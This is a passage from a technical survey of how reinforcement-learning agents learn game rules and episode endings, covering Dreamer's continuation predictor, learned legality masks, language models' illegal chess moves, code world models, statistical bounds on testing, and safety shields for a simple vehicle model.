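Here $G_t$ is the return from step $t$, $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $v_t$ is the estimate of a value network called the critic, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between that estimate and the rest of the imagined trajectory. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.997. When $c_t = 0$, the return is just the current reward. A rules engine has the same effect on the value of a finished game, but here the model predicts the flag $c_t$.

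Predicting termination was not always a standard part of Dreamer. *Maximum Entropy Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists a termination classifier among its changes to the original Dreamer, but notes that many implementations already had one. Recent variants keep it. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) removes image reconstruction but still trains a continuation output. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) and *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both describe a continuation output as part of the standard Dreamer model.

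*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, the successor to DreamerV3, but does not describe how the model would predict the end of an episode. The formula for the return still includes $c_t$, while the loss for the agent's outputs covers only actions and rewards.

A separate output is easier to test, because engineers can compare it with recorded episodes and count missed and premature endings. MuZero has no such output, so Guei and colleagues had to use its values to judge how it handles endings. But the continue predictor uses logistic regression, which gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1 for any finite score. Steps after a real ending therefore still get some weight, and some weight is lost at every step where the episode continues.

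### How a one per cent error compounds

Suppose an episode never ends, so the true continuation probability is 1, and the model predicts 0.99 at every step. After 100 steps, the weight on future rewards is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

An error that would look negligible in a test of single predictions thus removes 63% of the value of anything that happens 100 steps ahead. The average effect is the same if the agent samples the end-of-episode flag instead of multiplying by the probability of continuing, since about 37% of imagined episodes last 100 steps.

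DreamerV3's discount alone reduces the weight of a reward 100 steps away to $0.997^{100} \approx 0.74$, and the error reduces it further to 0.27. An agent that can have a reward of 50 now or 100 after 100 steps should wait, because the later reward is worth 74. With the error, the agent values the later reward at only 27 and takes the 50.

For an agent that earns 1 point per step indefinitely, the correct discounted total is $1/(1-0.997) \approx 333$. With the error, it falls to $1/(1-0.997 \times 0.99) \approx 77$. Short imagined trajectories do not prevent this. DreamerV3 imagines only 16 steps, over which a factor of 0.99 per step still leaves 85% of the weight, but the critic has to estimate the return from all later steps. A critic trained only on imagined returns would learn from targets with the same error and settle at about 77. DreamerV3 also trains its critic on recorded trajectories,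 with a smaller weight, which may correct part of the error.

MuZero avoids this problem in board games. It uses a discount factor of 1 and doesn't multiply values by a continuation probability, so a result twenty moves away counts as much as an immediate one.

### A missed checkmate and a missed crash

In a board game, a model that fails to recognize the end of the game mostly wastes simulations. There are no rewards after the end, and if the network keeps predicting the correct result, imagined moves past that point do not change how the search compares real moves. The real game still stops when it should, whatever the model predicts.

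The loss is much larger when the agent earns reward for as long as it keeps running and the episode ends in a crash or a death. For the agent that earns 1 point per step, a crash with no penalty of its own means losing about 332 points of future reward. If a shortcut brings 2 extra points but has a 1% chance of causing a crash, the expected loss is 3.3 points, so the agent should not take it. But if the model recognises only half of the crashes and predicts normal operation after the others, the expected loss in the model is 1.7 points, and the shortcut looks worthwhile. The policy then learns to take the shortcut, which still causes a crash 1% of the time in the real environment.

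An explicit penalty for crashing does not solve this if the model must also predict the penalty, because a model that fails to predict the crash will probably fail to predict the penalty. A list of legal actions does not help either, because the environment allows the action that leads to the crash.

Endings like these are also rare in the training data. In the Minecraft task that Hafner and colleagues used for DreamerV3, an episode ends when the player dies or after 36,000 steps. A predictor that always output "continue" would be right on more than 99.99% of the steps in a full-length episode but miss its only ending. Cross-entropy penalizes each confident miss heavily, but misses are so rare that they add little to the average loss. The shortage can get worse as the player improves, because it dies less often and its recent experience contains fewer deaths.

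Collecting more examples on a physical machine may be unacceptable because, as Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap point out, running a partly trained agent on a robot is often unsafe. They trained Dreamer 4 entirely on 2,541 hours of existing recordings of people playing Minecraft. The choice of recordings can introduce a further bias. When training Dreamer 4's policy and reward predictions, they drew half of the sequences from recordings in which the player accomplished one of the set tasks. They trained the dynamics only on the other half, sampled uniformly, because a model fitted to successes would generate overly optimistic futures. Uniform sampling removes that bias, but it doesn't add examples of crashes if none were recorded.

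## Networks trained to predict which actions are legal

DreamerV3 has a separate output that predicts when an episode ends, trained on recorded episodes. Engineers can treat legality the same way by giving the network an output for each action and training it on which actions the environment allowed or refused. A search can then use a predicted list of legal actions at every node, whereas MuZero relies only on low prior probabilities to avoid illegal moves. The list is still a prediction, so it can include illegal actions or omit legal ones.

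### Taking the mask away after training

An agent can learn part of the rules without an output that predicts which actions are legal. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask from their trained μRTS agents, the average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the 4 × 4 map, 25.9 on the 10 × 10 map, and about 17 on the two larger maps.

On the largest map, roughly a quarter of the unmasked agents' actions still selected a usable unit, compared with about 0.3% for a random choice. The agents had probably learned where their own units usually stand, because training had raised the scores of units whose orders led to reward, and each player starts every map with one base and one worker.

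In another version, Huang and Ontañón used the mask to choose actions but computed the training update from the unmasked probabilities, which restores the gradient that masking removes from illegal actions. These agents reached a return of about 40 on the three larger maps and almost 60 on the smallest, where they learned to cross the map for more resources. But their policies changed abruptly between updates, and on the largest map they needed 49% of the training run to reach the target return, compared with 18% with ordinary masking. Huang and Ontañón did not test these agents without the mask, so it is unclear whether they learned the rules from the extra gradient.

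### A mask output for searches that try every action

*Assessing Policy, Loss and Planning Combinations in Reinforcement Learning* (Oliveira and Oliveira, 2022) trains an agent to predict legality directly. Like MuZero, the agent learns latent states, rewards and values, but it has a mask function in place of a policy network. The mask function scores each action in a latent state with $M(s,a)$, from 0 (illegal) to 1 (legal). Each recorded position includes its list of legal actions, which provides a correct answer for every action, unlike MuZero's policy targets.

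The mask is meant for searches that MuZero's low priors cannot steer. Breadth-first minimax, for example, expands every action down to a fixed depth and then works back from the values at the bottom, so it would expand the illegal moves too. The same problem affects a search that goes to promising nodes first but evaluates all the children of each node it expands. With a mask, the agent can discount those children before their values count:

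$$Q_M(s,a) = M(s,a)\,Q(s,a) + \big(1 - M(s,a)\big)\,c_{\text{penalty}}.$$

With a perfect mask, legal actions keep their values and illegal ones get the penalty. In theory the penalty should be minus infinity, but then any legal action with a mask score below 1 would also get minus infinity. Oliveira and Oliveira therefore use a milder penalty, which is −1 in noughts and crosses. Suppose a legal move is worth 0.6 and has a mask score of 0.95, so its masked value is 0.57 − 0.05 = 0.52. An illegal move that the network values at 0.9 gets −0.91 if its mask score is 0.05, but it overtakes the legal move once its mask score exceeds 0.8. The formula is a soft constraint inside the search, and it fails when the mask wrongly gives an illegal move a high score or a legal move a low one.

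Small errors in the mask scores can also add up. One of their search methods sets a position's value to the average value of its actions, weighted by mask score. That would work badly in chess, where AlphaZero's encoding has about 4,637 illegal moves in a typical position. If each had a mask score of 0.01, their combined weight would be about 46, more than the combined weight of the 35 legal moves even if each of those scored 1. Setting all scores below a threshold to zero would remove this effect, but would also block any legal move that scored below the threshold.

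The best agents averaged 0.48 points per game at noughts and crosses against an opponent that played at random except to block three in a row. Oliveira and Oliveira estimate that a very good player would average about 0.5. The result shows that the method can work in a small game. It does not show how much the mask contributed, because they did not train the same agent without it and their other two environments have no illegal actions.

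### Learning from refusals in a text game

Many environments don't provide a full list of legal actions and only reject illegal ones when the agent tries them. In *Learn What Not to Learn*, Zahavy, Haroush and colleagues (2018) studied this case in Zork, a text adventure from the late 1970s in which the player types commands such as "open the mailbox". When a command makes no sense, the game prints a message such as "you cannot take that". The researchers turned these messages into a yes-or-no signal and trained an action elimination network to predict it. A second network estimated the long-term value of the remaining commands.

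For each command $a$, the method fits a linear model to features $x(s)$ of the situation, which come from the last layer of the elimination network. It removes the command when

$$\hat\theta_a^\top x(s) - \sqrt{\beta\, x(s)^\top V_a^{-1} x(s)} > \ell.$$

The first term is the predicted chance of a refusal. The square root measures uncertainty, and it is large when the agent has seldom tried the command in similar situations, as recorded in the matrix $V_a$. The agent therefore drops a command only when a cautious estimate of the refusal rate exceeds the threshold $\ell$. Zahavy and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$ and $\ell = 0.6$. With a single feature that always equals 1, and $V_a$ equal to one plus the number of attempts, the left-hand side after seven refusals in a row is 0.875 − 0.25 = 0.625. This exceeds 0.6, so the seventh refusal removes the command.

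Zahavy and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, this rule never removes a valid action during training. For invalid actions, they prove only a limit on how often the agent will try one before the rule removes it. Both results assume that the expected refusal signal is a linear function of the features and that no valid action has an expected signal above $\ell$. In the experiments, the features came from a network that kept changing and $\beta$ was fixed, so the proofs apply to an idealised version of the agent.

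In one part of Zork, the agent had 215 commands to choose from and did about as well as an agent with only the 35 useful ones. The full game has a maximum score of 350. After a million steps, the agent reached 39 points with 131 commands and 16 points with 1,227, both records at the time. But a year later, *Comprehensible Context-driven Text Game Playing* (2019) reported a stable score of 40 after a million steps without action elimination, so other improvements could bring a similar gain.

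Learning from refusals suits a game in which a refused command uses up one turn. It does not prevent forbidden actions, because the environment does not refuse them. The agent also has to attempt each kind of mistake several times before the learned rule blocks it.

### One language model in place of the rules engine

The most complete learned substitute for a rules engine in board games so far is Google DeepMind's multi-action-value model, described in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024). It is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained entirely on text records of chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting row), Connect Four and Hex. Given a position and a move, it writes out the next position. It then lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning after each, or gives the result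 if the game is over. AlphaZero's search took next positions, legal moves and final results from its rules engine, and this model generates all three itself.

Each output has its own correct answer in the training data, so the model learns legality from explicit examples. The researchers sometimes asked for more moves than the position allowed, so that the model would learn to stop when it ran out of legal ones. They also shuffled the order of the moves, which lets the model add a skipped move later in the list. It could not do this if the moves had to be in alphabetical order.

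The tree search stores each position as text. To extend a line of play, it gives the model the parent position and a move, then reads the new position, the legal moves and their values from the model's reply. Unlike MuZero, it takes the legal moves from the model even at the root, so the legality of the chosen move depends on the model's accuracy.

Schultz and colleagues measured that accuracy on chess puzzles from the website Lichess and on randomly generated boards that never arise in normal play.

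| Measure | Puzzles | Random boards |
|---|---|---|
| Best move is legal | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| Share of listed moves that are legal | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Share of legal moves that are listed | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Next position is correct | 1.000 | 0.996 |

The second row measures false permissions and the third measures false prohibitions. With about 35 moves on a list, an error rate of 0.003 would put an illegal move on about one list in ten if the errors were spread evenly. Even the better figure does not guarantee legal play as a hard constraint would. If 99.9% of moves are legal and the errors are independent, about 4% of 40-move games will include an illegal move.

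False permissions can have a large effect in this search. The prior gives every listed move a minimum share of exploration, so a move listed by mistake always has some chance of being explored. The value of a new position is the highest value of any move on its list, so one illegal move with an inflated value can determine the position's value.

The system nevertheless played chess very well. Schultz and colleagues estimate its Elo chess rating at 2,923 without search, 2,988 with 100 simulations per move and 3,209 with 2,000. The strongest setting of Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine, scored 3,474 in the same tournament. The estimates are based on ratings from fast games, and Schultz and colleagues warn that their searches are too slow for those time limits. Memorisation explains little of the system's strength, because almost none of the positions between moves 20 and 50 had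 appeared in training.

The Hex results do not test the learned rules. The final model had too little training in tracking Hex positions, so the search used an ordinary game engine for legal moves, next positions and endings. Training for the other games also relied on engines, with Stockfish and a Connect Four solver supplying the values of moves. The method removes the engine from play, but training still requires a large collection of games and a reliable program to label them. Such a program may not exist for a factory or a power grid.

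### Malformed replies and plausible mistakes

A language model can produce text that does not describe a position. Schultz and colleagues guard against this with a parser that translates each reply into a position, a list of moves and their values. If the reply breaks the required format, the search gives that node a value of minus infinity and avoids it from then on. They therefore describe the search as robust to hallucinations.

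The guard catches only malformed replies. A reply that puts a bishop on the wrong square, or lists an illegal move in correct notation, still parses, and the search uses it as if it were correct. In the earlier noughts-and-crosses position, where squares 1, 2, 3 and 5 were occupied, a list containing square 3 would have the same format as a correct list. To reject it, the parser would have to check whether square 3 was empty, which would require part of a rules engine.

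The guard can also rule out legal moves. Square 7 was Cross's only defence in that position. If the model garbled its description of the board after that move, the search would discard the defence because of a formatting error.

Schultz and colleagues also trained a version that writes an entire search tree in one reply. It produced a tree of the requested shape for 99.6% of 5,980 positions, but a tree of the right shape can still contain illegal moves.

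### How errors compound over fifty steps

At the random-board accuracy of 0.996, the probability that a line of 50 steps contains no wrong position is

$$0.996^{50} \approx 0.82,$$

if errors at different steps are independent. About 18% of such lines would go wrong somewhere. Over ten steps the figure is 4%.

Errors may well cluster, for example in positions where castling is possible, but this cannot make the result much worse. With an error rate of 0.4% at each of 50 steps, at most 50 × 0.4% = 20% of lines can contain an error, however the errors are distributed. If they all fell in the same lines, as few as 0.4% of lines would be affected. Clustering would therefore usually lower the average share of lines with an error, though a system that often met the difficult positions would do worse than this average.

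The model is more accurate on positions like those in the puzzles, where its accuracy rounds to 1.000. Its error rate there is therefore at most about 0.05%, and if errors are independent, at least 97.5% of 50-step lines would be free of them. Some errors are also harmless. The model's notation for chess positions includes move counters as well as pieces, and a wrong counter rarely affects the best move.

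The number of branches matters as well as their length. A search with 2,000 simulations uses the model to generate about 2,000 positions, so at an accuracy of 0.996 it would introduce about eight errors. An error near the root could affect a large part of the tree, while one at a leaf might affect only a single evaluation.

### Illegal moves by general language models

General language models' training data includes a great deal of text about chess, but the models are not separately trained to predict which moves are legal in each position. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, measured how often these models propose illegal moves. They gave each model a position as text and asked for the best move, allowing one attempt and providing no tools or list of legal moves. The test used 500 opening positions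 that each appear in at least 1,000 master games, 500 positions reached after each side made ten random moves, and 500 boards with randomly placed pieces.

| Model and setting | Known openings | After random moves | Random boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
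| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking off | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The researchers collected the GPT-5 answers in September and October 2025 and the others in March 2026. The GPT-5 figures are for moves given as a starting square and a target square, while the other two rows use standard chess notation, so small differences between models mean little. In standard notation, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was wrong on at least 70% of the random boards. The figure for Claude includes many answers that hit a length limit before giving a move. Without those, its rate on random boards was 54.3%.

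The rules of chess are the same in all three sets, so Pleiss and colleagues treat the increase as evidence that the models do not apply the rules reliably in unfamiliar positions. Part of the increase comes from checks, which a player must deal with at once. The player to move was in check on 54% of the random boards but on only 0.4% of the opening positions. Positions with a check accounted for between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves on random boards, depending on the model. Illegal moves also became more common on random boards without a check, but by a smaller amount.

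The multi-action-value model chose an illegal best move on 0.4% of its random boards. This is far below GPT-5's 12.4%, although the two tests are not directly comparable because Schultz and colleagues generated their own boards. Two likely reasons for the gap are that the specialised model was trained directly on legal moves and that chess made up a far greater share of its training data.

Putting a list of legal moves in the prompt greatly reduces illegal moves. In the benchmark *ChessArena* (2025), Qwen3-8B-Chess, a chess version of a small open model, made illegal moves 30.7% of the time without the list and 0.2% with it. For the reasoning model Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, the rate fell from 8.7% to 0.3%. But a model can still choose a move that isn't on the list. GPT-4.1 did so 3.7% of the time in a mode that imitates blindfold chess. A model with a low illegal-move rate can also fail in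 other ways. Without a list, OpenAI's o3 made illegal moves 1.6% of the time in the standard mode, but 51.1% of its answers were in a format that the program could not read.

Retries reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) let models request the board and the legal moves through tool calls, and gave them three attempts at each step before they forfeited. Each model played 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. Models without special training in reasoning lost 71.9% of their games through invalid actions or failure to move in time, compared with 24.4% for reasoning models. These losses were caused by misused tools as well as illegal moves. The strongest model, o3 with medium reasoning effort, won every game.

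When Kolasani and colleagues removed the list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 61.7% to 36.7%, while o4-mini's rose from 73.3% to 86.7%. With only 30 games per setting, the rise could easily be due to chance. Putting the list directly in the prompt, instead of providing it on request, raised o4-mini's score to 93.3%.

Three attempts may not be enough to produce a legal move. If a model proposes an illegal move 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, it will fail three times in a row on 2.7% of its turns. Over 40 turns, the chance of at least one such failure is about 67%. The program that checks the moves keeps illegal ones off the board, as MuZero's root mask does. But a mask always leaves the agent with a legal move to play, whereas a model that keeps proposing illegal moves forfeits the game.

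## Learned rules written as program code

A language model that makes illegal moves may still be able to write an accurate program for the rules. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro forfeited all 200 of its backgammon games through illegal moves when it chose the moves itself. It also wrote a backgammon program that was right on 99.93% of test transitions.

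A code world model is a learned model that a language model writes as readable, executable code. A tree search can run on this code as AlphaZero's search ran on a rules engine, but the code, unlike the engine, is not guaranteed to be correct.

### From a rules text to a program

Lehrach and colleagues give the language model the rules in ordinary English and the records of five games played with random moves. The model then writes a set of Python functions with fixed names. One lists the legal actions in a state. Another returns the next state and determines whether the game has ended. The rest give the rewards, what each player can see, and the probabilities of chance events such as dice rolls.

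The first draft often contains mistakes. For noughts and crosses, a language model might write this function:

```python
def legal_actions(state):
    return [sq for sq in range(1, 10) if state["board"][sq] == " "]
```

The code checks only for empty squares, so it would still list legal moves after Nought had won with 7. The game record has no legal actions at that point, so comparing the two exposes the error. Adding a line that returns an empty list when either player has three in a row corrects the error for every position.

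Lehrach and colleagues automate this comparison with unit tests, which are small checks on individual parts of a program. For each recorded transition, the tests check whether the program reproduces the state, the observations, the rewards and the legality of the action without crashing. The share of tests the program passes is its transition accuracy. When a test fails, the language model gets the error message and writes a new version of the program. This repeats until every test passes or the limit of 500 calls is reached.

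Repair can proceed as a conversation, with each new error message added to the previous exchange. The alternative is a tree search over programs, which keeps earlier versions and can return to one if a repair goes wrong. The search chooses which version to repair next by Thompson sampling. It draws a random score for each program from a distribution that reflects how promising the program looks, then picks the program with the highest score. This favours programs that pass many tests, but also gives programs that have been repaired only a few times a chance of being picked.

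Both methods worked well on games without hidden information. Backgammon took about 13 calls with the conversation method and 17 with tree search. Lehrach and colleagues used tree search for the other experiments because it can backtrack, which helps with harder games.

### Ten games and their forfeits

Four of the ten games were new, so the language model could not have memorised their rules. Lehrach and colleagues tested each program on 10,000 transitions from 100 further games, in which some players moved at random and others used tree search with the true rules.

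| Game | Test transition accuracy | Average calls to the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 100% | 2.0 |
| Connect Four | 100% | 2.0 |
| Generalised noughts and crosses (new) | 100% | 2.4 |
| Generalised chess (new) | 100% | 5.2 |
| Backgammon | 99.93% | 16.8 |
| Quadranto (new, hidden information) | 100% | 6.0 |
| Leduc poker (hidden information) | 99.8% | 4.4 |
| Bargaining (hidden information) | 98.3% | 23.0 |
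| Hand of War (new, hidden information) | 98.1% | 144.0 |
| Gin rummy (hidden information) | 74.6% | 500.0 |

Learning gin rummy used the whole budget, and the resulting program still failed 22% of its training tests. The paper's text gives somewhat higher accuracies than its results table. Lehrach and colleagues attribute the failures to the scoring, which has several stages: a player ends the hand by knocking, the opponent may add cards to the knocker's sets, and the program then has to count the unmatched cards and check for an undercut. Five sample games contain few examples of each stage.

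In matches, the agent searched with its program and did as well as or better than Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten games. The match software did not list the legal moves, so neither side had anything like MuZero's root mask, and an illegal move or a crash forfeited the game. Much of the agent's advantage came from Gemini's forfeits, which included 189 of 200 games of generalised chess in addition to the backgammon games. But search contributed too, since the agent won about 90% of its games of generalised noughts and crosses with no forfeits by Gemini.

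The exception was Hand of War, in which the program lost 118 of 200 games. It forfeited 50 of those, although its transition accuracy was 98%.

In gin rummy, the program forfeited 4% or 13% of its games against a random player, depending on who went first, and 94% against a search that used the true rules. The average scores imply that the games without a forfeit scored zero points. A competent opponent probably brings the game to the scoring stage, where the program's rules are wrong, while random play seldom gets there.

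In backgammon, search using the learned program won only 7% or 8% of its games against the same search using the true rules, even though the program was wrong on fewer than one test transition in a thousand. The low win rate contradicts Lehrach and colleagues' description of the two agents as similarly good across these games.

### When the hidden cards stay hidden

To search ahead in a card game, an agent has to guess what it cannot see, so the language model also writes an inference function. This function takes one player's observations and returns a possible history of the game, including the deal. A test runs this history through the program and checks that it reproduces those observations.

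In the experiments above, the five training records included the hidden cards. Lehrach and colleagues also tried withholding those cards entirely, which makes it impossible to test the hidden states. The only remaining checks are whether an inferred history reproduces the observations and whether the program crashes during some random play. A program can pass both and still have the wrong rules for whatever the player never sees.

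Inference accuracy on the test games fell from 100% to 67% in Bargaining and from 54% to 10% in gin rummy, but stayed above 95% in Leduc poker and Quadranto. The gin rummy program forfeited at least 97% of its games, even against a random player. In Hand of War, the program's results against Gemini improved and it stopped forfeiting, possibly because the language model was free to invent a simpler description of the state. A program can therefore still play reasonably with a less accurate account of hidden information, provided it gets the legal moves right.

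### Learning only the legality check

*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the transition function. The paper cites a chess competition on the website Kaggle in which illegal moves accounted for 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the paper's method, the language model writes its own harness, the code that connects it to a task. One function in the harness decides whether a move is legal, given the game's text, and the other proposes a legal move.

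During training, the code plays in ten copies of a game for up to 1,000 steps, and a run stops at the first illegal move or crash. The language model then receives up to five of the failures. Both functions need repair if the legality check approved an illegal move, but only the proposer does if the check rejected it. Thompson sampling again selects the version to repair.

The finished code can serve in three ways:

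- As a filter, it generates a set of legal moves, and the language model ranks them.
- As a verifier, it checks a move that the language model has chosen. If it rejects the move, the language model tries again with a warning.
- As a whole policy, it chooses the move itself, with no language model involved during play.

Lou and colleagues mainly studied the verifier. They trained harnesses for 145 text games, after removing any lists of available moves from the game text. On the 32 games they selected for closer evaluation, training took an average of 14.5 rounds of repair, and chess took 64. They then tested each harness in ten new runs of 1,000 steps and recorded no illegal actions.

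In 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its verifier won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. It won 64.8% of its matches against the same Flash model without a harness.

The whole policy, written as code, made no illegal moves on 16 one-player games and earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort. The lead could be due to chance, because it is small and GPT-5.2 played each game only five times at that setting. But the code costs almost nothing to run, while the GPT-5.2 experiments cost about $640.

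Lou and colleagues state that the harness prevents all illegal moves, but in their matches, illegal moves still occurred in 7 of the 16 one-player games when the language model chose the moves and the verifier checked them. The worst case was a sliding-tile puzzle, where 96.6% of moves were legal, up from 84.7% without the harness. In the test runs with no illegal moves, the moves seem to have come from the code's own proposer. A language model chooses different moves, so it can expose errors in the legality check that the proposer never triggers.

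The test also counts only illegal actions, so a legality check that wrongly rejects half of the legal moves could still get a perfect score.

### What 10,000 clean actions show

Suppose that each action has the same probability $p$ of being illegal, independently of the others. The probability that $n$ actions in a row are all legal is then

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

If $p$ is greater than about $3/n$, this probability is below 5%, since $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. A test of $n$ actions with no errors therefore gives 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 3 in $n$. For the 10,000 test actions in each AutoHarness game, this bound is about 3 in 10,000.

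At an error rate of 3 in 10,000, about 1.2% of 40-move games would still contain an illegal move. Lowering the bound to one such game in a million would require testing about 120 million actions without finding an error.

The actions in the test were not independent, since each run of 1,000 consists of related positions. If each run counts as a single trial, ten runs without an error show only that the chance of an error somewhere in a run is below about 26%. The evidence is stronger than that, but weaker than 10,000 independent actions would provide.

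In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) proves a general form of the bound, $\ln(1/\delta)/N$ for $N$ independent games and confidence $1-\delta$. The proof requires that the program be final before the test games are drawn. If the same games were used to repair the program, the language model may have fitted the program to them, so passing them is much weaker evidence. The AutoHarness test meets this requirement because it used new runs.

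The bound also holds only if situations come up as often in use as they did in the test. The rare en passant capture in chess shows what can go wrong. When a pawn advances two squares and lands beside an enemy pawn, that pawn may capture it as if it had advanced only one, but only on the next move. The chess text that Lou and colleagues print is from the start of a game and shows where the pieces stand. If the text keeps this form later in the game, it doesn't show which pawn has just moved. The capture could then be legal in one game and illegal in another with the same board, and no program that reads only the board could be right about both.

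Even a program that knows the last move can get a rarer case wrong. Suppose White has a king on a5 and a pawn on e5, Black has a rook on h5, and Black's pawn has just advanced from d7 to d5. The row is otherwise empty. If White captures en passant, both pawns leave the row and the rook attacks the king, so the capture is illegal. A program that checks one piece at a time would allow it, because removing either pawn alone leaves the other blocking the rook. If a position like this came up once in 100,000 actions, a test of 10,000 actions would miss it about 90% of the time.

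### Accurate on the test and still losing

A rule that rarely applies in random games may apply often in games between good players. Aguilar Martín built an example from a version of chess on a 5 × 5 board, one of the games Lehrach and colleagues had invented. He added a tiebreak that gives the win to the side with more material if neither side has captured the other's general after 100 moves. The tiebreak decides only 2.5% of random games, most of which end earlier, but about half of the games between players that use tree search.

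If the rules text omits the tiebreak, the program can learn about it only from the sample games. The probability that 40 random games never show it is

$$(1-0.0253)^{40} \approx 0.36.$$

In that case, a program without the tiebreak can have a transition accuracy of 100%.

To measure how much this hurts play, Aguilar Martín wrote such a program by hand and played a search using it against an identical search using the true rules. The search using the program scored 40.4%, counting draws as half, while the search using the true rules scored 49.5% against a copy of itself. Each figure comes from 2,400 games. The program agreed with the true rules on at least 98% of the states its own search visited, but its few errors were in states that decided the game. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini wrote 20 programs from the incomplete rules. Nine passed the test, and those nine did worse than the handwritten program,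 averaging 34.5%.

The expected harm from an untested rule can be written as

$$\text{danger} = \text{play cost} \times (1-r)^N,$$

where $r$ is the share of random games that reveal the rule, $N$ is the number of test games, and the play cost is the drop in score when the program lacks the rule. Here the play cost is 0.091, so the danger is 0.033 with 40 games and about 0.0005 with 200.

More test games make the test more likely to detect the missing rule, but the language model still has to correct it. In a further experiment, GPT-5.4 and its mini version wrote programs from the incomplete rules with initial samples of 40, 120 or 200 games, and received new games at each repair. None of the 120 programs included the tiebreak. Aguilar Martín then noticed that the error messages had not shown the correct results. He fixed this and ran 12 more attempts, which also failed. When the rules text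 included the tiebreak, the language model wrote it correctly on the first attempt.

He concludes that these models translate the rules they are given and do not infer missing ones from examples. A few trials with models from two other families gave the same result, but stronger models might do better. He also picked the tiebreak because it was both rare and decisive. None of the rules he tried in Connect Four was both, and he found almost no gap in small games with complete rules between test accuracy and play.

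Better-chosen test games can find errors that random games miss. In Beacon, a hidden-information game that Aguilar Martín designed, good players always reach the final round and random players almost never do. He wrote an inference function that was wrong only in that round. It passed all 8,156 checks on 2,000 random games, then lost all 1,200 matches. When he replaced one random game with a game played by a competent search, the test found four errors. But that search needed the true rules, which aren't available when a system has to learn them. An agent could instead record its own games in the real environment and test the program on those.

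For a small enough game, the test can cover every state and transition. Aguilar Martín checked a program for noughts and crosses on all 5,478 reachable states and 16,167 transitions. Its only errors were on 880 finished boards, where it still listed legal moves, as the first draft above did. These errors were harmless because the search checks whether the game is over before it gets the legal moves. The check is a proof for that program and that game. Shields synthesised from formal models rely on similarly exhaustive analysis, which is impractical for chess.

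### Smaller models and shallow tests

Smaller language models still struggle to write these programs. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to write a program in one attempt with no repairs. They first trained it on example programs, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for passing tests. On seven games not used in training, its average test score rose from 47.3% to 53.2%, compared with 66.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

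These averages combine very different tests. Some check only the structure, for example that every required function exists or that an unfinished game always has a legal move. Others check the rules, using about five short scenarios per game. On the rule tests, the trained model scored 14.4% and GPT-4o 33.8%, and both scored zero in gin rummy. Both models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. They do show that a program can look like a working game while getting most of the rules wrong. Serapio and colleagues did not measure play, and they warn that a program could pass their tests and still contain bugs that weaken the search. A language model wrote the scenarios, so some may be wrong.

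### What readable rules add

A program has two advantages over a neural network that predicts legality. People can read it to check whether it contains a rule, as Aguilar Martín did for the tiebreak, and can correct the rule without retraining anything. Errors also need not build up over a line of play if the program has the right rules for every state in that line.

A wrong rule in the learned program gives the same wrong answer every time it applies, so more simulations will not average the error away. If the real environment lists the legal actions, the agent should therefore use that list as a mask at the root of the search tree and rely on the program only for the imagined positions below it.

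AutoHarness learns only from moves the environment rejects, so it cannot learn to block a forbidden action that the environment accepts. Someone has to write the prohibition into the rules text. Otherwise, a program can match every recorded transition and still allow the action.

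## Shields built from a known safety model

A shield has to look more than one step ahead, because an action can be harmless now but leave no safe way to continue. Engineers compute a shield from a safety model, which describes how the parts of the environment that matter for safety can change. The shields in this section use a model that people wrote, not one estimated from data.

### A vehicle that can no longer stop

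Suppose a vehicle has speed $v$ and $d$ free cells ahead of it. At each step it changes $v$ by at most 1, then moves forward $v$ cells. It crashes if $d$ falls below 0.

At $d = 3$ and $v = 2$, accelerating to 3 uses up all the free cells without a crash. But the vehicle can then slow only to 2, so it must crash on the next step. Keeping the speed at 2 leaves one free cell, which is just enough to slow to 1, move one cell and stop. Braking to 1 immediately is also safe.

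A mask that removes only the actions that crash immediately would allow all three choices. MuZero's root mask is also a one-step filter. Checking two steps ahead would catch this case but miss others. For example, at $d = 5$ and $v = 2$, a vehicle that accelerates to 3 has two free cells left. It can brake to 2 and use them up, but it is then certain to crash on the next step. The check has to cover more steps as the vehicle's speed increases.

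A shield avoids choosing a fixed lookahead by working out which states are safe indefinitely. Under full braking from speed $v$, the vehicle moves $(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 0$ more cells, so it can avoid a crash exactly when

$$d \ge \frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

The shield permits a new speed only if the state after the move satisfies this inequality. From $d = 3$, moving at speed 3 would leave no free cells, but three are needed, so the shield blocks it. Moving at speed 2 would leave the one free cell that is needed, so the shield permits it.

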